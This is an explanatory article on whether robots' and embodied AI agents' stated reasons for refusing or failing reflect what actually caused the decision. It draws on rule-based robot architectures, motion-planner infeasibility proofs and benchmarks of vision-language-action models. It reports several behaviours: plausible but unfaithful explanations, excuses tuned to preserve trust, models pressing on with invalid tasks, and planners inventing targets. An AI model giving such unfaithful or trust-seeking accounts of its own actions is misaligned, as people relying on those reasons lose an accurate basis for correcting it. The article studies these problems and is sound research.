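# Faithful explanations of refusals and decisions by robots and other embodied AI agents

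## What is a faithful explanation of a robot's refusal?

A robot refuses a request when something in its decision process rules out the requested action. Some robots also give a reason, which may be a number, a label on a camera image, or a sentence in plain English. The explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the refusal, so even a true and sensible reason is unfaithful if it played no part in it. Roboticists have adopted much of their vocabulary for this problem from research on language-processing systems, as robots have come to run on similar networks.

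### Agents, policies and reasoning text

An embodied agent perceives a physical or simulated world and acts in it through a body, such as a robot arm or a car. Its policy is the function that maps what it observes, plus any instruction, to an action. Some policies rely on a value estimate, or Q value, which is a learned estimate of how well things will go if the agent takes a given action in its current state. In the simplest designs, the agent takes the action with the highest Q value. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, give "the action had the highest Q value given this state" as a sample explanation from such an agent.

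A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Some VLAs also write a few lines before they act, perhaps a description of the scene and a justification for the coming move. Researchers usually call this reasoning text "chain of thought". Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write such a policy as

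$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o)$$

where *o* is the observation, *z* the text and *a* the action. The last factor is the network producing text from the observation. The factor before it is the network producing an action from the text *and the observation again*. That second *o* matters a good deal: it leaves a route from the camera to the wheels that skips the text altogether. So the text can come before the action without being what produced it.

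### The sponge

In a hypothetical case, someone tells a kitchen robot "Bring me the sponge", and the robot stays where it is. Its log for that moment has four entries, and each implies a different remedy.

| Log entry | What a person does who takes it for the cause | The change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate for picking up the sponge: 0.12 | Moves the sponge somewhere easier to grasp | Raise the estimate |
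| Detector score for "sponge": 0.31 | Turns on a light, wipes the lens | Raise the score |
| Scores for three readings of the request: 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, against a cut-off of 0.80 | Tells the robot which sponge | Lift the top score above 0.80 |
| Written sentence: "There is no sponge on the counter." | Puts a sponge on the counter | Replace the sentence |

All four entries can be accurate at once, for example if the sponge is mostly under water in the washing-up bowl. If the value estimate is a probability of success, it implies that about one attempt in eight would work, which may well be right. Only one yellow corner of the sponge is visible, so the detector's score of 0.31 is reasonable. The request is ambiguous because the household also owns a bath sponge and a sponge cake. And there is no sponge on the counter.

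Suppose that only one check in the robot's software can keep it still, and that this check compares the score of the top reading with 0.80. The top reading scores 0.45, so the robot stays still. Only the third entry explains the refusal, though the other three are true of the kitchen and the robot. Another robot could have an identical log but a different check, such as one on the detector score, so the log alone is not enough to identify the cause. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for language systems, makes the general point that a model does not always use the information it contains. Language models, for instance, encode tense and number even when the task doesn't require them. Similarly, this robot contains the 0.31 but does not use it in the refusal.

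We can settle this with a counterfactual, by asking whether the robot would have acted if that entry had been different. If we change the three reading scores to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 and leave everything else alone, this robot sets off. If we only raise the detector score to 0.95, or only rewrite the sentence, it stays. Changing one quantity while holding the rest fixed is an intervention, and most of the serious tests of faithfulness are interventions of some kind.

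Foutter and colleagues give a driving example. A fallen tree blocks the lane, the car changes lane, and its text cites the tree. If the text is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed. Their strictest definition applies the same idea to the text itself. If the written manoeuvre is changed from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the planned path must turn right, with no remaining influence from the camera image. They also point out that text can match the scene, be coherent and agree with the action without being faithful, because the network may compute the action in a way that doesn't depend on the text.

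Real robots are more complicated than the sponge robot. The detector score might feed into the value estimate. The 0.31 would then be part of the reason for the 0.12, and both could lie on the decision path, the chain of computations that turns an observation into the chosen action. Or two separate checks might each rule out the action. In that case, the robot still wouldn't take the action if a tester raised only one of the numbers, and a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered.

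### Faithful, plausible and correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme examples. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful, but no human would find it convincing. If we instead asked people how they would decide and presented their answer as the model's reasoning, they would find it very convincing, even though it had nothing to do with the model.

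Refusals need one more term. A correct reason is a good reason for refusing in the given scene, whether or not it moved the agent. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) divides such reasons into objective ones, where evidence shows that non-compliance is necessary, and normative ones, where the machine complies with some law or ethical norm instead of the command. It also lists five questions that the roboticists Briggs and Scheutz would have a robot settle before it adopts a goal:

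- Does it know how to do this?
- Is it physically able to?
- Do its other priorities and the timing allow it?
- Does its social role oblige it?
- Would doing it violate a norm?

A "no" to any of the first four, or a "yes" to the last, looks like a correct reason to decline. But a refusal can be perfectly justified on one of these grounds while the robot in fact stopped for something else. (The terms are not settled. Some authors use "correctness" for what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness.)

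Each of these properties can hold without the other two. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of a reason that is only faithful. It describes a hypothetical network that learns to drive by copying a human, from images that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the training data but fails on the road. "The car braked because its brake light was on" is a faithful explanation of this policy, but it would convince nobody and is no reason to brake. In the paper's experiments, the same fault appeared in simple control tasks and video games when the policy could see its previous action. In Pong, that policy predicted the expert's held-out moves better than a policy without the extra information, but played worse.

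An engineer who read that explanation would probably blame the explanation method first. Lyu and colleagues note that an odd explanation can mean either that the model works in an odd way or that the explanation is wrong. Anyone who rejects explanations just because they look odd would also reject the one that exposes the brake-light fault.

A robot can give a plausible reason for refusing that is not the reason it refused. Suppose the sponge from the earlier kitchen example is on the counter, behind the kettle. The robot stops at its 0.80 cut-off, as before, and prints "There is no sponge on the counter." Its owner, in the next room, finds this reasonable, but the statement is false, and the robot stopped because of the cut-off.

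In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar real case in ORION, a driving model that answers questions about the scene before it plans a path. In simulation, ORION's text matched its changes of speed better than the text of the two other models they tested matched theirs, and a passenger would look for just this kind of match. They then fed ORION a text that had accompanied braking at every step along an empty road. The planned distance shrank at 81.9% of steps, and at 81.4% when the same words were in random order. So the text affected the driving, but not through its meaning, and a passenger who read it as a reason would be mistaken.

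A reason can be correct without being convincing or faithful. Suppose the sponge is soaked in bleach, and the robot, which cannot detect bleach, prints "The sponge has bleach on it" because its language model learned to produce sentences like that. The owner doesn't believe it because she thinks she rinsed the sponge an hour ago. The statement is true and gives a good reason not to hand her the sponge, but the robot again refused because of the cut-off.

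Asking people whether they like an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with the reasons a human would give also fails, because a faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes, and in those cases the model may not have followed the human reasons.

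Showing that explanations help people does not show that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany right answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the model works.

They also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a neural network. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and for which inputs. That seems right for robots. "The request was ambiguous" might faithfully explain most of a robot's refusals in a cluttered kitchen but poorly explain its refusals near a hot stove.

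### What a wrong reason costs

The most obvious harm of an unfaithful explanation is that it leads people to fix the wrong thing. The sponge robot's owner reads that there is no sponge on the counter, so she puts one there. The robot still doesn't move, because she needed to say "the dish sponge".

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested whether telling people the cause of a robot's failure helps them identify the fault and choose a remedy. A simulated robot had to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and sometimes it stopped. This robot had tried and failed, whereas the sponge robot refused, but a bystander faces much the same problem. If the robot failed to detect the milk carton, the carton could be absent or hidden, and the two call for different help. The researchers showed such failures to 70 people without expertise. Some got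 no explanation, some read only that the robot could not find the object, and others also read why, for example that the object was hidden from view. Those who got the cause improved significantly more at identifying the fault than those who got no explanation or only the failed action. They also improved more than the no-explanation group at choosing the remedy. The fullest explanations, which added the last step the robot had completed, helped even with faults that nobody could see in the scene, and a bystander cannot see a score below a cut-off either. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand from known causes, so the experiment did not test how much harm a wrong explanation does.

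In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves with a highlighted stretch that supposedly marked what an AI had based its classification on, and asked them to predict the classification. There was no AI. The researchers built the data themselves so that they would know the true answer. People averaged 69.0% when the highlight was fully in the right place and 62.5% when 85% of it was, a difference too small for a firm conclusion. The average fell to 54.4% at 70% overlap and 52.5% at 55%, so with a moderately unfaithful explanation, most people did about as well as they would have by guessing (50%). The study tested curves rather than robots' decisions, and even perfect highlights helped only some of the participants.

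The other harm is misplaced trust. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation she takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. An explanation that looked like nonsense would at least make her wary.

People seem to prefer plausible explanations to faithful ones. Ehsan and colleagues trained a network on the remarks of people thinking aloud as they played the arcade game *Frogger*, to produce human-sounding reasons for a game-playing agent's moves. They did not require the reasons to match how the agent chose. They then showed 53 people three robots that differed only in what they expressed. The robot with human-sounding reasons ranked first, the one that only announced its moves ranked second, and the one that printed bare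 utility values ranked last, although those values are the closest of the three to what a value-based agent computes with.

*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot deviated from a person's directions and gave various excuses. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed external factors and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. "There is no sponge on the counter" is an external reason of this kind. A manufacturer that tuned its robot's explanations for customer trust would have a strong incentive to favour such reasons, even when something else had stopped the robot.

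Explanations also don't reliably help people recognize when they should reject an AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of people taking advice from an AI, explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may not be able to rely on their own sense of understanding either. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings of the explanations tracked how well the participants predicted the decisions only when the explanations were fully accurate.

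## Which part of a robot decides to refuse?

The sponge robot was easy to explain because only one check could stop it. Most robots have several parts that can stop an action, and these parts work with different quantities. A faithful explanation has to cite the quantity that the responsible part used.

| Component | What decides | What a faithful explanation must cite |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit check on the command | A condition that turns out false, such as "this speaker may give me orders" | The condition and the fact that made it false |
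| Motion planner | Whether a search finds a collision-free path before it ends | How the search ended, and its limits |
| Scoring rule over skills | The requested skill's score against the scores of the alternatives | The requested skill's score and the winner's |
| Confidence cut-off | A confidence score against a fixed number | The score and the cut-off |
| Separate safety guard | A veto rule, applied to an action that another component chose | The rule and what triggered it |
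| Network trained to decline | The network's output for this image and instruction | Whatever in the input moved the output |

### Checks on the command

Explicit checks are the easiest to explain, because a programmer wrote each one and the software can record which one failed. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built such checks into the control software of a Nao, a small humanoid robot. A command has to pass five checks, which cover knowledge, physical ability, priority and timing, social role, and norms.

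Few people object to a robot that declines for one of the first three reasons. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) argues for the other two with examples of robots that lack them. One robot follows a stranger down the street because he asked it to. Another works for a contractor who wants one more plank for the floor, and it rips a board off the neighbour's fence. Both robots know how to do these things and are able to do them.

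The software doesn't take the five questions in that order. It goes through four steps:

1. The dialogue component works out whether the speaker wants the robot to do something.
2. It asks the goal manager, which stores the robot's action scripts, whether any script would achieve that. If none would, the robot replies that it does not know how.
3. It asks the belief component whether the robot's rules support adopting the goal. If they don't, a function looks up the facts that blocked the goal and builds the reply from them.
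4. The goal manager runs the script. If the script fails, the dialogue component fetches the recorded reason and puts it into the reply. If there is no recorded reason, the robot just says "Sorry, I cannot do that."

Social role and permissibility both belong to step 3, where the rule is

$$\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

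The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and nothing permits it to leave the goal undone. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation unless the programmers reserved that goal for administrators. Anyone may leave an action undone if it could harm an agent, including the robot, but for no other reason. The robot doesn't separately check its physical ability before the script starts, so it would presumably detect a broken leg only at step 4.

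In the demonstration, the Nao stands at the edge of a surface and a person tells it to walk forward. The robot has no belief about danger yet, so the goal passes step 3. The script switches on the sonar, detects nothing to stand on and fails, and the robot replies that it cannot do that "as there is no support ahead". When the person repeats the command, the robot now believes there is no support, so the harm rule applies and the goal fails at step 3. The script never starts, and the robot replies, "But, it is unsafe." The person then promises to catch the robot, which is an exception to the harm rule, and the robot walks on the next command.

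Both replies are faithful, but swapping them would make them unfaithful. "It is unsafe" would have been true the first time, and a good reason to stay put, but no safety rule had blocked anything yet.

The weak spot is the function that composes the reply at step 3, which Briggs and Scheutz wrote by hand for particular cases. If a stranger orders the robot to walk off the edge, there are two reasons to refuse, because the robot has no obligation to obey him and the walk is unsafe. The reply may then depend on which case the programmer put first. Briggs and Scheutz presented their videos as a proof of concept and had not yet evaluated the system more widely.

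Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, tidied this up into four types of failure, which the robot checks for in a fixed order:

- **Action ignorance:** no script exists for some action that the command requires.
- **Obligation failure:** the speaker lacks the authority to order it.
- **Condition failure:** a precondition at the top of the script is false, for example because an obstacle blocks the way.
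- **Execution failure:** something goes wrong after the script has started.

When a robot fails to execute an action, the only information it has may be that it commanded the motors to engage and they didn't. A faithful explanation has to report only that, because "the motor is broken" would be a guess.

Once the robot has the failure type, it fills in one of four templates using the goal, the failed action and the reason. The shortest produces "I cannot prepare the product because I cannot weigh the product." The next replaces the failed action with the reason, that the scale is occupied. The two longer templates also say that preparing a product requires weighing it. All four describe the same stop faithfully, but the shortest doesn't mention the occupied scale, which a bystander could do something about. When the researchers showed videos of the robot to 100 people online, those who heard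 the shortest version picked the right remedy less often than those who heard any of the others.

Thielstrom and colleagues say these explanations accurately represent how the robot operates, rather than interpreting a black box after the event. The design supports this claim, because the same result that aborts the script also fills the template. Their study doesn't test it, though, because they staged the robot's halts for the camera and added the generated sentences afterwards.

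### When one rule outranks another

A robot can also refuse because two of its rules conflict, in which case their relative strength is part of the cause. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, imagine a robot in a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot's owner wants both, but the robot can afford only one. One rule requires it to leave with everything the owner wants. A stronger rule forbids it to leave with anything it hasn't bought.

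The robot counts violations of each rule and compares the counts for the stronger rule first. The weaker rule matters only when those counts are equal.

| Course of action | Unpaid items taken (stronger rule) | Wanted items left behind (weaker rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses, leave the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch, leave the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch, steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
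| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

Stealing is worse in the first column, so the second column doesn't affect the decision. "Stealing is against my rules" would be incomplete as an explanation, because leaving the watch behind is also against the robot's rules. When someone asks why it did not leave with everything, the robot replies that it could have, but this would have broken more important rules. If the person keeps asking, it describes the theft it would have had to commit and says this would have been worse than leaving without the watch.

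If someone instead asks why the robot didn't *buy* everything, it answers that this was impossible. The two answers rightly differ, because the robot doesn't have enough money to buy both items, while a rule forbids taking both. When someone asks why it bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule. A system tuned to sound convincing might have made up a preference for glasses.

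All of this assumes, as Kasenberg and colleagues state openly, that the robot computed its behaviour from these rules. If we attached the same explanation program to a robot that had learned to shop by copying honest customers, the program would produce the same sentences about important rules, but they would be unfaithful.

A follow-up paper, *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020), lets a robot trade off rules of equal priority by weight. If the robot can satisfy either one rule of weight 5 or two rules of weight 2, it satisfies the first, because 5 is more than 2 + 2. If the two rules each had weight 3, it would satisfy them instead. An explanation would then have to give the sum, since neither rule alone outweighs the first. On a poster about this work, Kasenberg and colleagues describe the planner as impractical for nontrivial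 domains, so the method is still far from being usable in a real shop.

Some robots have learned the ranking from examples. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, discuss an eldercare robot that scores every possible action on seven duties, such as minimizing harm to the patient and respecting her autonomy. It then sorts the actions using a principle learned from ethicists' judgments and performs the top one. If it doesn't fetch a patient's medication, that is because another action ranked higher, and a faithful explanation has to cite both actions' duty scores. The original robot could not explain its choices. Liao and colleagues translate its knowledge into formal arguments that lead to the same choices, but the robot itself still chooses by sorting.

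### "No path found" and "no path exists"

A motion planner looks for a way to move the robot from its current posture to the desired one without hitting anything. It searches the configuration space, which has one dimension for each joint, so each point represents a whole posture. Many planners sample points in this space and try to connect the collision-free ones into a path. Given enough time, such a planner will find a path if one exists, but it can run forever if none does, so programmers set a time limit. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025), in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*, point out that reaching this limit does not guarantee that no path exists.

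A robot whose planner stops searching after ten seconds can faithfully report "I found no path in the time I had." "There is no path" may also be true, but it would not faithfully explain why the robot stopped, because the robot would have stopped even if there were a path that took eleven seconds to find.

Planners sometimes miss paths that exist. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues asked a simulated robot to move its arm from above a table to below it. Their planner starts from a rough guess at the path and improves it. It found no path from its standard guess, a straight line, but found one from a different guess. The faithful explanation of the first failure is therefore the bad starting guess, and the researchers' program reports this. If every new guess also fails, the program prints "Unfeasible or hard problem", which is all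 anyone could conclude from that evidence.

To show that no path exists, the robot needs a proof. Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, define one as a closed surface in configuration space, given by an equation $\mathcal{M}(q)=0$, that meets two conditions. Every point on the surface must be a posture in which the robot hits something. And the start and the goal must be on opposite sides:

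$$\mathcal{M}(q_{\text{start}})\,\mathcal{M}(q_{\text{goal}})<0$$

Any path would have to cross the surface, and crossing it anywhere would cause a collision. Their method learns a candidate surface from the planner's own samples, cuts it into small pieces and checks them for collisions. The cutting and checking took over 95% of the running time in their earlier version. They made this work about a hundred times faster by moving it to graphics processors, and tested the method on arms with five and six joints.

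Thomas and colleagues divide the space into a grid instead. They assume at first that every cell is free, mark cells as blocked when they find collisions there, and stop when the blocked cells separate start from goal. This saves a lot of work because they don't have to check every cell, which took about 58 minutes for one four-joint arm with 36 positions per joint. They also skip some checks because if an arm's second link hits something, it will still hit it however the later joints bend. They report results for arms with up to seven joints.

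As a middle option, a planner that has been unable to add new samples for some time can give a probabilistic estimate that the problem is infeasible, according to the review *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2023). "There is probably no path" would then be a faithful explanation.

Even a full proof covers only what is in the planner's model. Li and Dantam's proofs cover the shapes of the robot and the obstacles but not, for example, whether the motors are strong enough. If the robot's map still contains a chair that someone removed yesterday, a proof that no path exists may be valid for the map even though the real path is open.

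### Scores, guards and trained networks

A robot that uses a scoring rule can refuse a request even if nothing forbids the action. It scores each of its skills and runs the one with the highest score, so "picking up the sponge scored 0.12" explains little until we know that waiting scored 0.30. With a confidence cut-off, the robot compares a score with a fixed number, which is as much a part of the cause of its decision as the score.

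A safety guard raises a different problem, because the part that refuses is separate from the part that chose the action. Briggs and colleagues describe "ethical governing mechanisms" that are added to an existing reasoning system and can veto what it proposes. Suppose a guard stops an arm from picking up a cup because someone's hand is too close, but reports only that the action failed. A language model generating the explanation for the owner might write that the cup looked slippery, and nothing it received would contradict that. For the explanation to be faithful, the guard has to pass on its reason along with the veto.

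A network trained to decline may produce its refusals through the same computation as its movements, with no separate check. Briggs and colleagues point out that systems that learn how to behave by observing people cannot justify a decision by citing a principle they never learned or represented. A network that also produces text can still write a sentence citing a principle. Testing whether that sentence is faithful requires changing the input or the network's internal quantities.

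Occasionally no part of the robot decides. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues review, a Nao robot protested when people told it to knock over a tower of soda cans it had just built. A hidden human operator was controlling the robot, which did no moral reasoning.

### When several parts would each have refused

Suppose the sponge robot has a second check. It moves only if the top reading of the request scores at least 0.80 and the sponge detector scores at least 0.50. The actual scores are 0.45 and 0.31. The robot still refuses if we raise only one score, so changing one at a time would reveal neither cause of the refusal.

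One solution is to test combinations of changes and look for the smallest set that lets the robot act. Brandão and colleagues do something like this for planners. Their robot could not reach a water tap, so the program tried the problem with different sets of constraints removed or relaxed. It reported that the task would be feasible if the planner dropped its speed limit and the target were 0.15 metres from its original position. The program also weighs the cost of the resulting movement, so it doesn't always return the smallest set. Testing combinations can take many runs, since ten checks give 1,023 combinations.

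Reversing the test takes less work. We repair every check except one and see whether the robot still refuses. If it does, that check was enough on its own to cause the refusal. Ten checks need only ten such tests, and in the sponge case both checks are sufficient. The reversed test misses causes that work only in combination, such as two small risks that together exceed a guard's limit. The ordinary test finds these, because removing either risk would end the refusal.

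The 2020 paper by Kasenberg and colleagues also explains violations by sufficiency. To show that a course of action breaks a rule, their program finds the smallest set of facts that proves the violation whatever else was true. For shoplifting, it is enough that the robot has left the shop, is holding the glasses and has not bought them. A second stolen item would not weaken this proof, but it would defeat a test of whether the robot would have been innocent without the glasses. The smallest proof would not include the second item, however, so a complete explanation has to list every sufficient set.

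The order of the checks also matters. When the Nao refused for the second time, the harm rule blocked the goal before the script could start. If we had deleted that rule, the script would have run, the sonar would have found the edge, and the robot would still have stayed where it was. By the ordinary test, the harm rule would not count as the cause, even though it stopped the robot and the sonar check never ran. The robot's log is better evidence here than the intervention, because it records which check ran and failed. A complete explanation would be "The safety rule stopped me, and without it the sonar check would have."

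If the robot had started well away from the edge, neither check would have blocked the command. Removing the edge would therefore have changed the decision, even though disabling either check alone would not, so the result of a counterfactual test depends on whether the tester changes the scene or the software. The person's promise to catch the robot created an exception to the harm rule, but the sonar check must also have stopped blocking the robot for it to walk, and Briggs and Scheutz do not explain how that happened.

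A robot that reports only the first failed check can be faithful every time and still exasperate its owner. She might explain which sponge she means, then learn that the kitchen is too dark. The robot could instead run the remaining checks after the first failure and report everything that failed. This works for checks on authority or confidence, which take almost no computation, but not for checks that depend on an earlier answer. For example, a planner can't look for a path to a sponge that the robot hasn't located. To be faithful, the robot should report that it hasn't run those checks yet.

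## How can a refusal be told from a failure?

The explanations discussed so far assume that some part of the robot refused. If a programmer wrote a check that can refuse tasks, the log shows whether that check refused. Many VLAs have no such check, and their only output is movement. When the arm stops without having fetched the sponge, a bystander can't tell whether the network declined the task or tried and missed.

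Suppose a robot is asked to bring a sponge when there is none in the kitchen. Its arm reaches for the usual spot by the tap, closes on nothing and stops. The robot didn't refuse, so "I didn't bring it because there is no sponge" doesn't explain a refusal, even though it is true and would have been a good reason to refuse.

### Reaching for things that are not there

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed almost exactly this in *LIBERO-PRO*. They altered the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks on which VLAs often score above 90%. One task is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm still grasped at the spot where it usually stands. When they put alphabet soup there, the arm grasped the soup. The arm also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was just "xxx".

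Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policy replays a memorized movement without checking that the object exists. They give these cases as illustrations and don't say how often they occur. They did measure the effect of moving the object, and found that the success rates of two models, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero once it was more than 0.2 units from its usual position.

A benchmark that records only success would score both the empty grasp and a refusal as "dressing not in basket".

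### Comparing each failure with a normal run

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, therefore recorded how the arm moved as well as whether it finished. They altered LIBERO tasks so that each had a false premise. Each new instruction contradicts itself, names an object that isn't in the scene, assumes a spatial relation that doesn't hold, or requires something physically impossible. Each of the 1,413 resulting cases appears with and without a prompt telling the model to check the premises, for a total of 2,826 tasks.

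Eight VLAs attempted every task from five starting states. Hou and colleagues paired each false-premise attempt with a run in which the same model received the original, valid instruction, from the same starting state and under the same prompt condition. To diagnose failures, they used only pairs in which the model completed the valid task but did not reach that task's goal under the false premise. Requiring success on the valid task keeps a model that can't pick up bowls from being mistaken for one that refuses to.

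They compared the two runs on three measures:

$$\text{target approach}=\frac{A_{\text{false}}}{A_{\text{valid}}},\qquad \text{similarity}=e^{-d/0.10\,\text{m}},\qquad \text{suppression}=1-\frac{I_{\text{false}}}{I_{\text{valid}}}$$

*A* is how much closer the gripper gets to the original target than it was at the start. *d* is the average distance between the two paths, after an algorithm aligns them to allow for differences in speed. *I* is the average strength of the motion commands. All three measures run from 0 to 1.

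Suppose the gripper starts 40 cm from a bowl. It gets within 2 cm in the valid run and within 12 cm in the other run, so it closes 38 cm and 28 cm, and its target approach is 28/38, or 0.74. If the paths are 5 cm apart on average, the similarity is 0.61. If the commands are 80% as strong, the suppression is 0.20. An arm that refused by staying still would have a target approach of 0 and a suppression of 1.

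The results below are for the standard prompt, which doesn't mention premises. The last three columns cover only the failed runs described above.

| Model | Completes valid task | Reaches original goal despite false premise | Target approach | Similarity, first 20 actions | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
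| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

False premises lowered completion for every model, by 17.3 percentage points for π0.5 and by 56.2 for OpenVLA. But in OpenVLA's failed runs, the gripper still made 69% of its normal approach to the target on average, with commands only 37% weaker than usual. Hou and colleagues call this pattern "failed persistence", meaning that the robot keeps pursuing the invalid task without completing it. Counting only completions would therefore make OpenVLA look like the most cautious of the eight models.

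The paper emphasizes that similarity over the first 20 actions averaged above 0.650 for every model. This is probably its weakest evidence, because an arm that didn't move at all could score as high. If the gripper normally travels 8 cm in a straight line during those actions, a motionless one would be about 4 cm on average from where it would normally be, which gives a similarity of 0.67. Target approach and suppression are more convincing, since a motionless arm would score at the opposite extreme on both.

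Failed runs also varied widely around these averages. In a quarter of each model's failed runs, the gripper made at least about 90% of its normal approach. In others it made much less, and Hou and colleagues say that not every failure should count as persistence. Even a low target approach doesn't establish a refusal, because the arm may have moved toward a different object.

The false-premise instructions also differ from the valid ones in wording, so some of the drop in completion may come from unfamiliar sentences. Zhou and colleagues found that VLAs cope unevenly with rewording even when the meaning stays the same. A third run, with a reworded but valid instruction, would show how much of the drop comes from wording.

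The drop in completion depended on the kind of false premise. Self-contradictory instructions made almost no difference to π0.5, which reached the original goal in 93.8% of those cases and 95.0% of the matching valid runs. Averaged over the eight models, completion fell by 38.7 points for false spatial relations and 45.0 points for physically impossible requests. However, suppression stayed between 0.106 and 0.127 for all four kinds of false premise, so the larger drops did not come with any general tendency to stop.

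Telling the models to check the premises didn't reliably help. No model changed in the intended direction on all four measures, which were target approach, suppression, and similarity over the first 20 actions and over the whole path. With π0-FAST, the prompt lowered completion under false premises by 20.8 points, but it lowered completion of valid tasks by 38.8 points. With OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted these two models in general rather than made them more careful.

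### Planners that can decline in words

Some robots use a vision-language model to write a plan, which other software then carries out. A written plan makes it easier to see whether the model declined. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on 6,069 instructions, in eight categories, about real images of robot workspaces and household scenes. The models should have abstained every time, which in the paper means declining or asking a question first. The rates below pool the counts for all six models.

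| Category | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Asks for a rubber duck when there is none | 41.3% |
| Subjective request | Asks for the speaker's favourite drink | 25.0% |
| Contradiction | Asks for a block without touching it | 23.7% |
| Missing capability | Asks whether an orange smells bad | 17.9% |
| Underspecified request | Says "move that over there" without pointing | 12.0% |
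| False premise | Asks to turn off a monitor that is already off | 11.6% |
| Physical impossibility | Asks to put a keyboard inside a cup | 9.3% |
| Ambiguous object | Asks for "the wooden block" when there are several | 2.6% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained 39.0% of the time, and the worst, Qwen 3.5 27B, 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, abstained 16.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 abstained less often when set to reason for longer.

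The prompt accounts for some of this, because it instructed the models to say what they would do to complete the task and didn't mention declining. When Yeke and colleagues added a policy on abstaining and some examples, the abstention rate on a subset of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. These planners responded to instructions about declining far more than the VLAs in *ConflictVLA-Bench* did. But the benchmark Yeke and colleagues used contains only instructions that a robot should decline, so a planner that declined everything would score 100%, and the rates don't measure how many sensible requests the new prompt would block.

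Another language model sorted the answers into "act" and "abstain". It agreed with human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200, but it didn't grade reasons, so a planner that declined to fetch the missing duck would get full credit even if it gave the wrong reason, such as that the duck was too heavy.

Yeke and colleagues also used a language model to group the cases in which GPT-5.4 should have abstained but didn't. In 964 of them, GPT-5.4 arbitrarily picked one of several possible targets, and in 430 it invented a target that the image didn't support. A robot arm that tried to grasp an invented target would close on nothing, and its owner would see what looked like a clumsy grasp.

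A planner's "I can't" counts as a refusal by the robot only if the software that moves the arm waits for the planner's answer.

### "Not found"

*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an explicit way to decline. An agent moves through a simulated building to find an object in a particular room, and ends by reporting either the object or "NOT-FOUND". Each instruction with an absent target has a counterpart in which the target is present and the starting point and room are the same.

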